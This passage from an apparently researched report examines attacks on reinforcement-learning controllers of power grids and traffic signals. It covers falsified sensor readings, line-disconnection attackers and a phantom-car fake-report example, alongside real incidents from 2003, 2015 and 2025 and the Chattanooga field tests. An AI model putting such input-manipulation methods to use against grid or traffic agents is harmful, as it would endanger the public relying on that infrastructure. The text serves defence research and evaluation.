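The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the agent is trained under attack. Chung and Zhang let their agent learn normally for the first 1,000 of its 9,000 episodes. After that, in about half the cases, they replaced the grid's next condition with a falsified version before the agent learned from it. The reward still came from the true condition, so the agent learned to value actions that work even when its readings are wrong. They delayed the attacks because strong attacks early in training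 can make learning unstable.

The table gives the average reward for a day, with the total number of voltage violations over 50 days in brackets.

| How the agent trained | No attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | −7.11 | −23.34 (3,000) | −19.96 (5,437) |
| Against FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 (0) | −10.35 (257) |
| Against PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 (0) | −8.49 (0) |

Training against PGD eliminated the violations under both attacks, while training against FGSM left 257 violations under PGD. But FGSM is in effect a single large step of PGD, so the PGD-trained agent had already been trained against something similar. The tests included no trained attacker and no changes larger than those in training. The protected agent also used the equipment more heavily, since the PGD-trained agent made about 40 per cent more adjustments an hour under FGSM than under PGD.

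*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* reports the same pattern for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker disconnected lines on a 36-substation grid and the agent's readings were true. The 2020 competition winner normally survived 738 of 864 steps, but lasted only 46 against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Training against that attacker raised this to 333 steps, and also helped against attackers that chose lines at random. After training only against random disconnections, the agent lasted just 24 steps against the trained attacker. Training an agent on random faults therefore may not prepare it for deliberate ones.

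Even 333 steps cover only about 28 hours of a three-day test. The study also found that an attacker trained on one agent could defeat another, so keeping an agent's code secret is not enough to protect it.

The studies had different results on whether adversarial training worsens normal performance. Chung and Zhang's agents did slightly better without an attack after this training, and the competition winner survived all 864 steps. In CityLearn, the robust agent used more electricity than the ordinary one on normal days. Under the weaker white-box attacks, its performance fell less, but it still used more electricity. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore advise against adversarial training as a general defence for homes like those in CityLearn. They found it more useful against the imitation-based attack, and think it might suit a large storage plant, where a bad decision affects many more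 people.

The difference may come from how well each agent performed when trained without attacks. On the 123-bus network, that agent learned more slowly and broke the voltage limits even on normal days, so training with attacks may have improved basic control as well. The CityLearn agent had less to gain. It also trained against very large changes to its readings, up to about half the normal range for electricity prices, and an agent that learns to rely less on price readings cannot make full use of them.

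Limiting the agent's choices was a less demanding defence. When Broda-Milian and colleagues compared two versions of one learning algorithm, the hard-to-detect attack raised consumption by 10.4 percentage points if the agent could choose any charging rate, but by 2.5 points if it had 20 fixed levels. With fixed levels, a small change in the readings often doesn't change the agent's decision. This version performed almost as well as the SAC agent on normal days.

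### What the simulations leave out

All these results come from simulators, and the attacker usually has very broad access. In the gradient attacks on grid agents, the attacker can change every reading or every voltage and must compute new changes at each step. Doing this on a transmission grid would be very hard. A home battery is a more realistic target because all its inputs arrive at one device.

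The experiments also put the false values directly into the agent's input, after any state estimation. Tjhay and colleagues justify their 10 per cent limit with an earlier finding that state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. Whether it can detect them depends on how accurate the meters are. In the three-bus triangle, the true flows are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Changing each by 10 per cent in the direction that most disturbs the balance around the loop gives 0.11, 0.18 and 0.11. If the typical meter error is 0.02, the test statistic $J$ is about 1.3, below the alarm threshold of 3.84. If the typical error is 0.005, $J$ is about 21, which triggers the alarm.

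Even without an alarm, the estimator would weaken this attack. It passes on the flows that best fit the readings, here about 0.097, 0.193 and 0.097, so the errors that reach the agent shrink from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. An attacker could avoid this by making only changes consistent with the grid model, but would then have fewer ways to push the agent towards a bad action. An experiment with a working estimator between the attacker and the agent would show how much danger remains. Agents that read meters or sensors directly do not have this protection.

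The simulated grids are also simpler than real ones. *RL2Grid* notes that real transmission grids have hundreds to thousands of buses, and that operators cannot connect every element to every busbar. Grid2Op disconnects an overloaded line after a set time, whereas real operators do all they can to stop the line overheating. The simulator also carries out each of the agent's decisions without human approval, so the survival figures do not account for a dispatcher with an independent source of readings, who might stop some of the worst actions.

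## Three incidents in which grid operators lost a true picture: 2003, 2015 and 2025

In the experiments on trained agents, researchers chose the false readings and the damage stayed inside a simulator. Operators of real grids lost a true picture of their systems in North America in August 2003, in Ukraine in December 2015 and in Poland in December 2025. None of these incidents involved AI control, but they are useful evidence of what happens when a grid's live model or data feed fails. This is because investigators worked out what the operators could see and control, and an automatic agent would have depended on the same data and equipment.

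### North America, August 2003: a wrong line status and silent alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began just after 4 p.m. and interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

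The 2003 blackout started in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the transmission grid around Cleveland and Akron. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was supposed to spot problems that a single company might miss. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes, and its contingency analysis used the estimator's results. MISO still considered both tools to be under development.

At about 12:15 the estimator returned a solution with too large an error to accept. A 230-kilovolt line had gone out of service, but MISO's model still showed it in service because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for its status. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had good results from both tools by 13:07. To trace the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

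Nobody noticed until about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because a second line, Stuart-Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. This line was in the area of a neighbouring coordinator, PJM, and its status was not automatically linked to MISO's model either. An engineer suspected the line, but at 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly told him it was in service. He spent another 20 minutes looking for a solution before the operator phoned PJM.

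The Task Force found that losing Stuart-Atlanta did not significantly affect power flows or voltages on FirstEnergy's grid. The line mattered only because its wrong status stopped the estimator from working. Both times, the software exposed the mistake because the readings disagreed with a map that included a dead line. (An attacker who alters several readings together can avoid such a disagreement.) MISO lost the use of its estimator that afternoon because the repair was slow and incomplete.

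FirstEnergy's failure was harder to notice. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program in its energy management system (EMS) stalled. The EMS kept receiving correct readings and passing them to MISO and to AEP, a neighbouring utility, but the program no longer alerted operators to changes with a sound or an on-screen symbol. FirstEnergy had no system to warn them that the alarm program had failed. When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs, including the stalled one, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed it, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

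| Time | Monitoring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimator fails | |
| 13:07 | MISO has good results, but the automatic trigger is off | |
| 13:31 | | Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generator near Cleveland, trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop | |
| 14:40 | MISO's trigger is back on, but the estimator finds no solution | |
| 15:05 | | Harding-Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating |
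| 15:32 | | Hanna-Juniper line trips at 88% |
| 15:41 | MISO's contingency analysis works again | Star-South Canton line trips at 93% of its emergency rating |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator reports the fault to computer staff | Smaller lines are failing |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are fully automatic again | |
| 16:06 | | Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins |

All three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 ran at 345 kilovolts, and each had touched an overgrown tree.

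### Decisions that nobody took

Just before 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies. After the Harding-Chamberlin line failed, the grid was no longer N-1 secure, because losing the Hanna-Juniper line next would push a third line past its emergency limit. Under NERC's rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to restore a safe margin, but its operators did not know they had lost a line. They ran no contingency analysis, and Hanna-Juniper failed 26 minutes after Harding-Chamberlin.

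FirstEnergy's operators also had warnings by telephone. AEP called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a brief trip on Star-South Canton. The reports were true, but the operators checked them against a broken system and replied that they had seen no alarm. The control room had no wall-mounted map board, which might have shown the missing lines. It was 15:42 before an operator told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

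The Task Force calculates that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have averted the blackout. That was about 12 per cent of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon, and 2.4 per cent of the load that the blackout eventually interrupted. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing this and did not attempt it by hand.

At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power trades to relieve the Star-South Canton line, without knowing that the Hanna-Juniper line had tripped three minutes earlier. The cut would have done little anyway, because most of the power on the overloaded line was going to local customers.

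Working software might not have prevented the blackout. The Task Force also blames FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its neglect of tree-trimming and weak support from the coordinators. MISO's estimator could have warned of the danger after 15:05 only if it had the right status for the Harding-Chamberlin line, which is doubtful. MISO received signals that breakers had opened, but its software did not link them to the loss of the line, and its staff learned of it only that evening.

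### Ukraine, December 2015: attackers at the controls

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. The attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and its team did not independently review the technical evidence. The US government has since attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

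SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, give more detail in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers. They took at least 27 substations offline. The true number is probably higher, because Kyivoblenergo, just one of the companies, reported 30 disconnected substations.

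The attackers then made recovery harder by wiping computers and disabling devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators who regained their screens still couldn't close the breakers remotely. The attackers also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls, which stopped customers from getting through.

In Ukraine, the attackers caused the outage by opening breakers with valid commands, not by wiping the control computers. As SANS explains, a distribution grid that loses SCADA keeps supplying power until something changes its state, such as a breaker opening.

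To restore the supply, crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. With their control systems damaged, the companies were still running under constraints two months later.

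### Poland, December 2025: sites that stopped reporting

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, describes the aim as purely destructive. At the substations that connect the farms to the grid, the attackers damaged remote terminal units, which send readings to the distribution operators and receive their commands. The operators could no longer monitor or control these sites remotely.

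A remote terminal unit supervises the substation and relays messages. The farms kept generating without it because their turbines and solar panels don't need those messages. Losing the unit left the equipment in its existing state, much as losing SCADA alone would have done in Ukraine.

CERT Polska judges that the attackers' level of access still created a risk of disrupting generation. In two cases they also disabled devices that detect and isolate faults at a substation, so a short circuit there might have caused more damage than usual. According to the same report, Poland's grid would have stayed stable if all 30 farms had stopped producing. That conclusion applies to those farms and the conditions of that day. A country with more wind and solar power, or an attack on many more sites, might have less margin.

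On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a large heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed that attackers had also shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators responded quickly, and the homes did not lose heat.

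Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the infrastructure used in the attack largely matched that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Dragos, an industrial security company, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, the group it holds responsible for the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

### What an automatic agent would have received

| | North America 2003 | Ukraine 2015 | Poland 2025 (wind and solar farms) |
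|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Honest errors in the model and software | Hostile use of the control system | A cut data feed |
| Readings | Mostly correct, but the model was wrong or out of date | Probably correct until the links failed | Missing from at least 30 sites |
| Operators' commands | Available, but hardly used | Blocked, while the attackers' commands worked | Could not reach the sites |
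| Effect on supply | Blackout across an area of 50 million people | 225,000 customers cut off for hours | None |

In 2003, what an agent saw would have depended on where it got its data. An agent that used MISO's estimator might have received nothing for most of the afternoon, or it might have kept using the 13:07 solution. In that solution Eastlake 5 was still running and all three Ohio lines were in service, so any action the agent tested would have seemed safer than it was. Checking the age of the data would have shown that the solution was out of date.

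An agent that read FirstEnergy's SCADA data directly would have been better informed than the operators, because it would not have needed the alarms. It would still have lost its input, or received it late, during two periods of about 15 minutes each when both servers were down. FirstEnergy's automatic generation control also stopped in those periods, with no apparent effect on the blackout.

Good readings might not have been enough either. Many agents in the Grid2Op competitions do nothing until a line nears its limit, but the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 44 per cent of its rating because of a tree that no grid model included. The ratings were also optimistic, because FirstEnergy had calculated many of them for a wind of 1.9 metres per second, which cools the wires, and the air in parts of the Akron area was almost still.

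By 15:32 the data clearly showed the overload. The Star-South Canton line jumped to about 120 per cent of its normal rating and stayed there for nearly ten minutes before it tripped. An agent would have had time to respond, but only disconnecting customers would have contained the blackout. An agent trained in Grid2Op learns to avoid that action because losing a load ends the game.

In Ukraine, the breakers were in fact open, and neither CISA nor SANS and E-ISAC describe the attackers falsifying readings. An agent would probably have received a true picture at first and might have ordered the breakers to close. But the attackers could have reopened them, and the agent's orders would not have reached the breakers once the attackers had disabled the communication devices. An agent with authority over breakers could also have given the attackers another way to open them. SANS and E-ISAC suggest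 requiring confirmation of commands, or letting each workstation control only part of the grid. Applying the same limits to an agent would reduce the damage if it were hijacked.

In Poland, the agent's input would have had gaps, and the effect would have depended on how the software filled them. Suppose each of 30 farms was producing 20 megawatts when its link failed, and the wind then dropped until each produced 12. If the software kept the last value it received, it would overstate generation by 240 megawatts. The agent might then turn down other power plants when the grid needed their output. Meters at neighbouring substations could reveal the error, but distribution grids have few such meters.

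The agent would also have struggled to tell that its commands had failed. If it told a farm to reduce output, the order would not arrive and the stored reading would not change. It might then repeat the order, or cut the output of a different farm that was still connected. Software that marks the farm as unavailable, rather than unchanged, would avoid both mistakes.

A missing reading is therefore easier to handle safely than an old one that looks new. In FirstEnergy's control room, for example, the paper charts kept scrolling after the servers failed, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

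### Manual fallback

Grids can often run for a while without their control software if people can take over. This worked in Ukraine because the companies had crews to send, who could still close the breakers on site. SANS warns that utilities more reliant on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

The speed of manual switching depends heavily on the number of crews. For illustration, if 30 substations each need an hour of driving and switching, ten crews finish in three hours, but three crews need ten. Substations at wind and solar farms are typically unmanned, so a utility that relies on remote control may have few people nearby. An operator who lets an AI agent run more of the grid might be tempted to cut those crews or give them less practice. The operator would then find out during an attack whether enough crews remained.

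People also need to know when to take over. FirstEnergy's operators had control of their equipment for most of the afternoon, but they had no simulator training for emergencies and did not realise they were in one. Shedding load by hand would also have been slow, because few of the company's load breakers could be operated remotely. A fallback that depends on an operator noticing a silent failure is much weaker than one that starts when data stop or become too old.

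At the smaller Polish heat plant, staff began restoring the system at about 7:30, roughly half an hour after the shutdown. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* notes that the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. They could have interfered again. Reloading a clean copy of an AI controller would carry the same risk if the attackers still had access to its readings or commands.

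CISA advises utilities to plan for safe operation or shutdown assuming that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". For a grid with an AI agent, such a plan would need a way to cut off the agent's commands without going through the agent or its twin. It would also need readings from a source other than the twin, even if that source is only a crew at the breaker reporting by telephone.

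### Incidents in 2026

A limited search of news up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of an attack or failure affecting the digital twin or AI controller of a grid or city, but it did find reports of attacks on power systems. Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026) cites newspaper reports about a small, unnamed British generator. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, describes the hackers only as suspected Iranians. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026) repeats a newspaper's claim from late November, with no confirmed attacker or method.

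The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. CERT Polska disclosed the attack on the smaller heat plant more than seven months after it happened. The plant's owner had at first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance that day, and reported the shutdown for information only. An attack on an AI controller could look even more like an ordinary fault, because a trained agent sometimes makes bad decisions without interference.

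To tell the two apart, investigators would need a record of what the agent observed and ordered. In Poland, resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs. An operator who wants to reset an AI controller quickly after an incident would have to keep those records outside the controller.

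## Chattanooga's traffic twin and its control of real signals

In June 2021, software used live data to set the green times at four intersections in Chattanooga, Tennessee, without a person approving each change. The researchers then published the effect on traffic. The test is therefore better evidence about controlling real equipment than the Jiangsu voltage controller, whose settings probably never reached a generator. A separate project trained RL agents on a twin of another road in the city and reported much larger gains, but only in simulation.

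### What the twin contained

Oak Ridge National Laboratory and NREL began work on CTwin, the digital twin of Chattanooga's traffic, with the city and the state in 2018. The project aimed to cut the energy used by traffic across the region by 20 per cent. Two interstate highways meet in Chattanooga, and a city traffic specialist quoted in *Digital-Twin Project Green-Lights Traffic Congestion Improvements* (Frank, 2023) says that bypasses or ring roads would be prohibitively expensive.

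Sanyal and Jones (2020), in *Real-Time Data and Simulation for Optimizing Regional Mobility in the United States*, list the main data feeds as they stood in mid-2020:

| Data | Source | How fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Signal status | About 275 of the city's 350 signalised intersections | Every tenth of a second |
| Vehicle counts and turns | 72 intersection cameras, with 70 more planned | Live |
| Highway speeds, lane occupancy and vehicle types | About 280 radar sensors, roughly one every half mile | 30-second readings, delivered once a day |
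| Speeds on other roads | Navigation company TomTom | Near real time |
| Crashes and other incidents | Emergency calls, police records, the Waze app | Some lag |

CTwin also held the road network, signal schedules, weather readings and past traffic counts. Its data was a fraction of a second old at some traffic lights and up to a day old on the highways. The cameras, signal records and TomTom data conflicted. The twin later grew to include more than 500 live feeds from seven systems, according to Discovery Partners Institute's *Towards High Fidelity Digital Twins of Urban Systems*.

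The researchers tested changes in Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, and SUMO, an open-source one. Both move individual vehicles through a model of the streets. *Smart Mobility in the Cloud* (2023) describes the finished platform as a web-based tool for monitoring traffic, analysing it and controlling signals. Without signal control, the platform would be a digital shadow rather than a digital twin.

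### From camera to traffic light

The test site was a stretch of Shallowford Road between a shopping area and a highway. City engineers already knew it as one of the most congested places in Chattanooga, and it also stood out on the project's map of wasted energy. The control system ran from 11:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on four days. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a control loop that repeated roughly every five minutes.

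It began with fish-eye cameras above the intersections. These give a poor view of distant traffic, so the team used each camera to monitor the start of the road leading to the next intersection. They marked out virtual detectors in the camera image, which measure how much of the time a vehicle is in a patch of road. Some gave erratic readings, and the team kept those whose readings rose and fell sensibly with the traffic.

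The software averaged the last five minutes of readings and converted them into an estimated number of vehicles on each approach. For the highway ramps, it used TomTom speeds. Where it had no good reading, it assumed a constant level of congestion based on past observations, much as the Bornholm twin assumed a constant power factor. Averaging kept the signal timings from swinging back and forth, but they might take about eight minutes to fully reflect a sudden queue.

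Model predictive control then chose the signal timings. It uses a traffic model to predict how queues would develop under different settings, applies the best settings, and repeats the process with new measurements. It is a conventional optimiser and does not learn from experience.

One problem it had to solve was on the bridge over the highway, where westbound drivers turning left had too little green time and their queue blocked the road behind them, while drivers going straight had more green time than they needed. Suppose the signals repeat every 120 seconds, ten cars arrive to turn left each cycle, and one car can leave every two seconds. With 14 seconds of green, seven cars get through, so the queue grows by three each cycle and reaches 30 cars after 20 minutes. Moving six seconds of green from the straight-ahead traffic to the left turn lets all ten through.

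The optimiser ran in the cloud. A program on the city's network collected each new set of timings, checked that the roadside controllers could accept it and sent it on. The system then waited four minutes before measuring again. The model that controlled the lights counted vehicles on each approach and was much simpler than the detailed SUMO simulation, which played no part in this loop. Wang and colleagues describe the simulation under further work.

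### What kept the signals safe

The software changed only the splits, which are each movement's share of the green time in a signal cycle. The controllers kept their own sequence of movements and would still have timed the yellow lights and the all-red pauses. The roadside cabinets were a standard American type with a separate monitor that switches an intersection to flashing lights if conflicting movements get a green at the same time. Bad timing could therefore cause a long queue but was unlikely to send two streams of traffic into each other.

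Researchers and city engineers watched the camera views, the controllers' own panels and a dashboard of the sensor readings, so they could compare the software's counts with the cars they saw. A wrong count, whether from a poor camera angle or falsified data, would have directly affected the green times. They watched one highway exit separately to make sure that no queue reached the highway. After each session they restored the old timings. Wang and colleagues call a fail-safe critical, but they do not describe one that would have restored those timings automatically if the cloud service had failed.

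### What the field test measured

The researchers compared each day with the same weekday one week earlier and one week later. Delay is the travel time beyond what the trip would take on a clear road. The table covers noon to 1 p.m., the only full hour of control for which they report results.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, against the week before | −30.2% | −30.1% | −22.6% | −7.9% |
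| Delay, against the week after | −20.0% | −32.2% | −23.1% | −17.1% |
| Energy, against the week before | −4.8% | −2.9% | −3.9% | −1.1% |
| Energy, against the week after | −3.0% | −4.0% | −4.6% | −4.1% |

On average, delay fell by about 23 per cent and energy use by about 3.5 per cent. The reduction of "up to 32%" that Frank reports is the largest in the eight comparisons.

All eight comparisons showed an improvement, so the new timings probably helped, but how much is far less certain. Location data from connected cars showed a 45 per cent fall in delay over the same four days, about twice the TomTom figure. Traffic was also still changing as the pandemic eased, and a quieter week would have reduced delay even with the old timings. The fuel figures are a model's estimates based on vehicle speeds, not direct measurements.

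The energy saving is small partly because delay is only part of a journey. If a trip takes four minutes on a clear road and six in traffic, cutting the delay by a quarter saves 30 seconds, or about 8 per cent of the travel time. The car still needs fuel to cover the distance. The optimiser was also designed to reduce delay, without taking energy into account.

### How the results compare with the 20 per cent target

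The June 2021 saving was less than a fifth of the target, and it applied to only four of more than 350 intersections, at midday. It is very weak evidence of what the whole region could save.

A better-known energy saving, of up to 16 per cent, comes from an earlier and simpler experiment. Researchers computed new signal timings for Shallowford Road in advance, and the city ran them for three and a half hours one afternoon in February 2020. The simulation had predicted an 18 per cent saving. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Clearing congestion*, the project's leader, Jibo Sanyal, estimates that the real saving was as much as 16 per cent and suggests that combining methods could eventually save 35 per cent.

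This seems close to the simulation, but "as much as" describes a best case. *Offline Arterial Signal Timing Optimization based on Virtual Phase Link Model* reports overall energy reductions and higher speeds on some road sections, and leaves a more robust evaluation until after the pandemic's effects had subsided. The city liked the timings enough to keep them, and according to Frank it was still using them in June 2023.

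### A second twin, built in three stages

The RL study used a different twin, which covers a 2.1-mile stretch of Martin Luther King (MLK) Boulevard with 11 signalised intersections. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga led the work, with Oak Ridge among its partners. *A Three-Tier Incremental Approach for Development of Smart Corridor Digital Twins*, which draws on this twin and one in Atlanta, recommends building such twins in three stages because connecting live data to a simulator is complex and error-prone.

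The first stage is an offline model. Before each run, the team loaded recorded vehicle counts and turns into Vissim, and software imitated the signal controllers. The model runs much faster than real time, so it suits RL, which needs many attempts.

In the second stage, the simulation receives the recorded data as it runs, as if they were live. The simulated lights also follow the recorded status of the real ones, which removes any error from the imitation controllers. Researchers can replay the same day repeatedly to tell whether a strange result comes from the traffic or from a fault in their software.

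The third stage replaces the recordings with live feeds. Each vehicle count covers one minute and each count of turns covers ten, while the signals send their status ten times a second.

The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Developing an Energy-Conscious Traffic Signal Control System for Optimized Fuel Consumption*, the project's final report, describes discrepancies that such checks found. At a few intersections, detector counts differed by up to 20 per cent from the number of vehicles that should have arrived from the previous intersection. Some detectors were faulty, but cars were also joining and leaving the road between intersections, at places missing from the model.

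### Reinforcement learning on the MLK corridor

Each intersection has its own agent, which exchanges information with neighbouring agents. An agent observes how long vehicles have occupied the detectors and which direction has a green light. It either keeps the current green or switches to the movement with the most traffic, so the greens can come in any order. Rules enforce a minimum green time, time for pedestrians to cross, and the yellow and all-red intervals.

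The reward is based on an index called Eco_PI, which combines delay and stops. The final report gives its general form:

$$I = \sum_i \left(D_i + K_i S_i\right)$$

Here $D_i$ is the delay for traffic movement $i$, $S_i$ is the number of stops, and $K_i$ is the number of seconds of idling that burns as much fuel as one stop. Engineers commonly set $K_i$ at about 10 seconds. In the project's simulations, it was between 118 and 250 seconds for different cars and light vehicles, because accelerating back to speed uses so much fuel.

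With a penalty of 120, a car that stops and waits for 30 seconds adds 150 to the index. Keeping that car waiting for another 100 seconds adds 100 more, but avoids at least 120 if it saves another car from stopping. The index can therefore fall even when some drivers wait longer.

*Integration of Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Digital Twin* (Kumarasamy, Saroj and colleagues, 2024) compared the agents with actuated signals, which adjust their green times when detectors sense a vehicle. In simulation, the agents cut the index by 55.38 per cent over 24 hours and by 38.94 per cent at the evening peak.

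The gain depends heavily on the version of the agent and the rules of the test. The final report gives improvements of about 15 to 44 per cent for other versions, and some intersections did worse than with actuated signals. In one case, counting a car as stopped at 3 miles per hour or less, instead of only at zero, reduced the improvement from 24.7 to 21.4 per cent.

The index also exaggerates the effect on fuel, because it leaves out the fuel that cars burn while driving normally. When the project put simulated journeys through an emissions model, fuel use along the corridor fell by only about 5 per cent. (The report seems to have swapped its figures for fuel and carbon dioxide, since burning 603 grams of fuel would produce far more than 250 grams of carbon dioxide, but both fell by about the same percentage.)

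### The agents on real streets

In September and October 2023, the team disconnected the agents from the simulator and let them control real signals. The tests started with one quiet intersection and finished with several busy ones at once, including a demonstration at four intersections on 23 October. The agents sent requests to the existing controllers to hold, skip or end a green light.

The tests exposed several differences between the simulation and the street. In Vissim, the agents could observe how long vehicles occupied a detector, but the street system supplied only vehicle counts, so the team estimated occupancy from those. A command that had worked in the laboratory failed because the city's controllers ran an older version of the software. In September, the agents had trouble serving pedestrians at intersections without an automatic crossing phase. The team fixed this in October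 by passing on push-button requests.

The controllers also kept responding to cars their own detectors picked up, which interfered with the agents' choices. The team turned those detectors off and set the controllers to skip every movement the agent had not chosen. This gave the agents full control of the sequence, but it was a compromise on safety because a car that the agent's vision system missed could no longer trigger a green light.

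The final report concludes that testing under real-world conditions showed significant improvements in efficiency and environmental measures, but it gives no delay or fuel figures for the street tests. Those tests are good evidence that the agents could operate real signals and serve pedestrians, but not that they did so better than the system they replaced.

### Why the gains can't be compared directly

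| Where | Method | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowford Road, simulated | Timings computed in advance | Existing timings | Energy −18% |
| Shallowford Road, real, 2020 | Timings computed in advance | Existing timings | Energy down by up to 16% (estimate) |
| Shallowford Road, real, 2021 | Model predictive control | Weeks before and after | Delay −23%, energy −3.5% |
| MLK corridor, simulated | RL agents | Actuated signals | Index −55% over 24 hours |
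| MLK corridor, simulated | RL agents, another version | Imitated city controllers | Fuel −5% |
| MLK corridor, real, 2023 | RL agents | Nothing | No figures |

The 55 per cent and 23 per cent in the table are not directly comparable, because they measure different things and come from different roads, hours, control methods and starting points. They do not show that RL saves more than twice as much as model predictive control, or that a simulation exaggerates real gains by the same factor. The two estimates of energy or fuel savings, 3.5 and 5 per cent, are much closer together, but they are not a fair comparison either.

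A simulator can run both controllers on identical traffic, so any difference in the results comes from the controllers, whereas traffic on a real street changes from week to week. But simulated drivers behave as the programmers expect, simulated detectors never miss a car, and the agents were trained and tested in the same simulator.

The city could measure how much of the simulated gain occurs in real traffic by alternating between the agents and its usual timings on MLK Boulevard for several months, using the same sensors for both. It could then run the twin on the traffic recorded over those months and compare the twin's predictions with what happened.

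### Chattanooga since the tests, and Charleston

Planetizen's *Chattanooga Expands ‘Smart Intersection’ Network* (2023) reports that Chattanooga and its partners were adding sensors at 86 downtown intersections. In November 2025 the city announced a broad signal retiming and new camera detectors, which it says will allow real-time adaptive control (City of Chattanooga's *Major Signal Retiming, Technology Upgrade Intended to Smooth Commutes for Residents* (2025)). The announcement gives no measured results and does not mention RL.

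Researchers have mostly gone back to simulation. *Optimizing traffic signal control* adds pedestrian waiting times to the MLK agents' task. According to its *Digital Twin Research*, the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga is also building a twin of the whole city to answer planning questions, such as how traffic would change if Frazier Avenue had fewer lanes.

Charleston, South Carolina, is one of the cities now putting AI-enabled signals into regular use. Who's On The Move's *City of Charleston puts technology into action for safer Calhoun Street* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the city was activating adaptive signals and camera detectors along Calhoun Street, one of the busiest and most crash-prone streets on its peninsula. It was too early for measured results. The city wants fewer crashes as well as smoother traffic, so it will need a longer test than Chattanooga's eight hours.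 Serious crashes on a single street are too rare to show a trend in a few days.

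## False vehicle reports and traffic signals run by reinforcement learning

The RL agents that ran real signals in Chattanooga relied on the city's own roadside detection. Researchers are also designing agents that use reports from vehicles, which would help at intersections without sensors. But the city doesn't own the equipment that sends those reports. In simulation, false reports from one road can take green time away from real queues on the others.

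### From queues to a green light

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, describe a typical design, which they trained on a simulated copy of a real intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the agent receives the queue length and the front car's waiting time for each of eight lanes. A neural network then rates eight phases, each a set of movements that can safely have a green light together. The signal shows the highest-rated phase for the next ten seconds. If the lights have to change, the first three seconds are yellow.

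The reward for each decision is

$$r = \frac{W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{after}}}{200} + \frac{Q_{\text{before}} - Q_{\text{after}}}{40}$$

where $W$ is the total waiting time, in seconds, of the cars at the front of the lanes and $Q$ is the total number of cars queuing. A decision that cuts the front waits by 40 seconds and the queues by four cars earns 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3. Training therefore favours phases that clear long queues and serve drivers who have waited a long time. Saleh and colleagues froze the policy after training, so bad results during an attack could not teach the agent to distrust a report.

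### Phantom cars at a two-road junction

Suppose road A has two cars waiting, the first for 10 seconds, and road B has eight, the first for 20 seconds. A trained network learns its own weighting, but a simple stand-in is to divide the number of cars waiting by 40 and the first car's wait in seconds by 200, then add the two. The road with the higher score gets the green. Road A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and road B scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so road B gets the green.

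Now an attacker adds ten phantom cars to road A's report. Road A's score rises to 0.35, so it gets the green light instead. If one car can leave every two seconds, the two real cars are gone after four seconds, and the light stays green for another six seconds with the road empty. Meanwhile, two more cars join the queue on road B.

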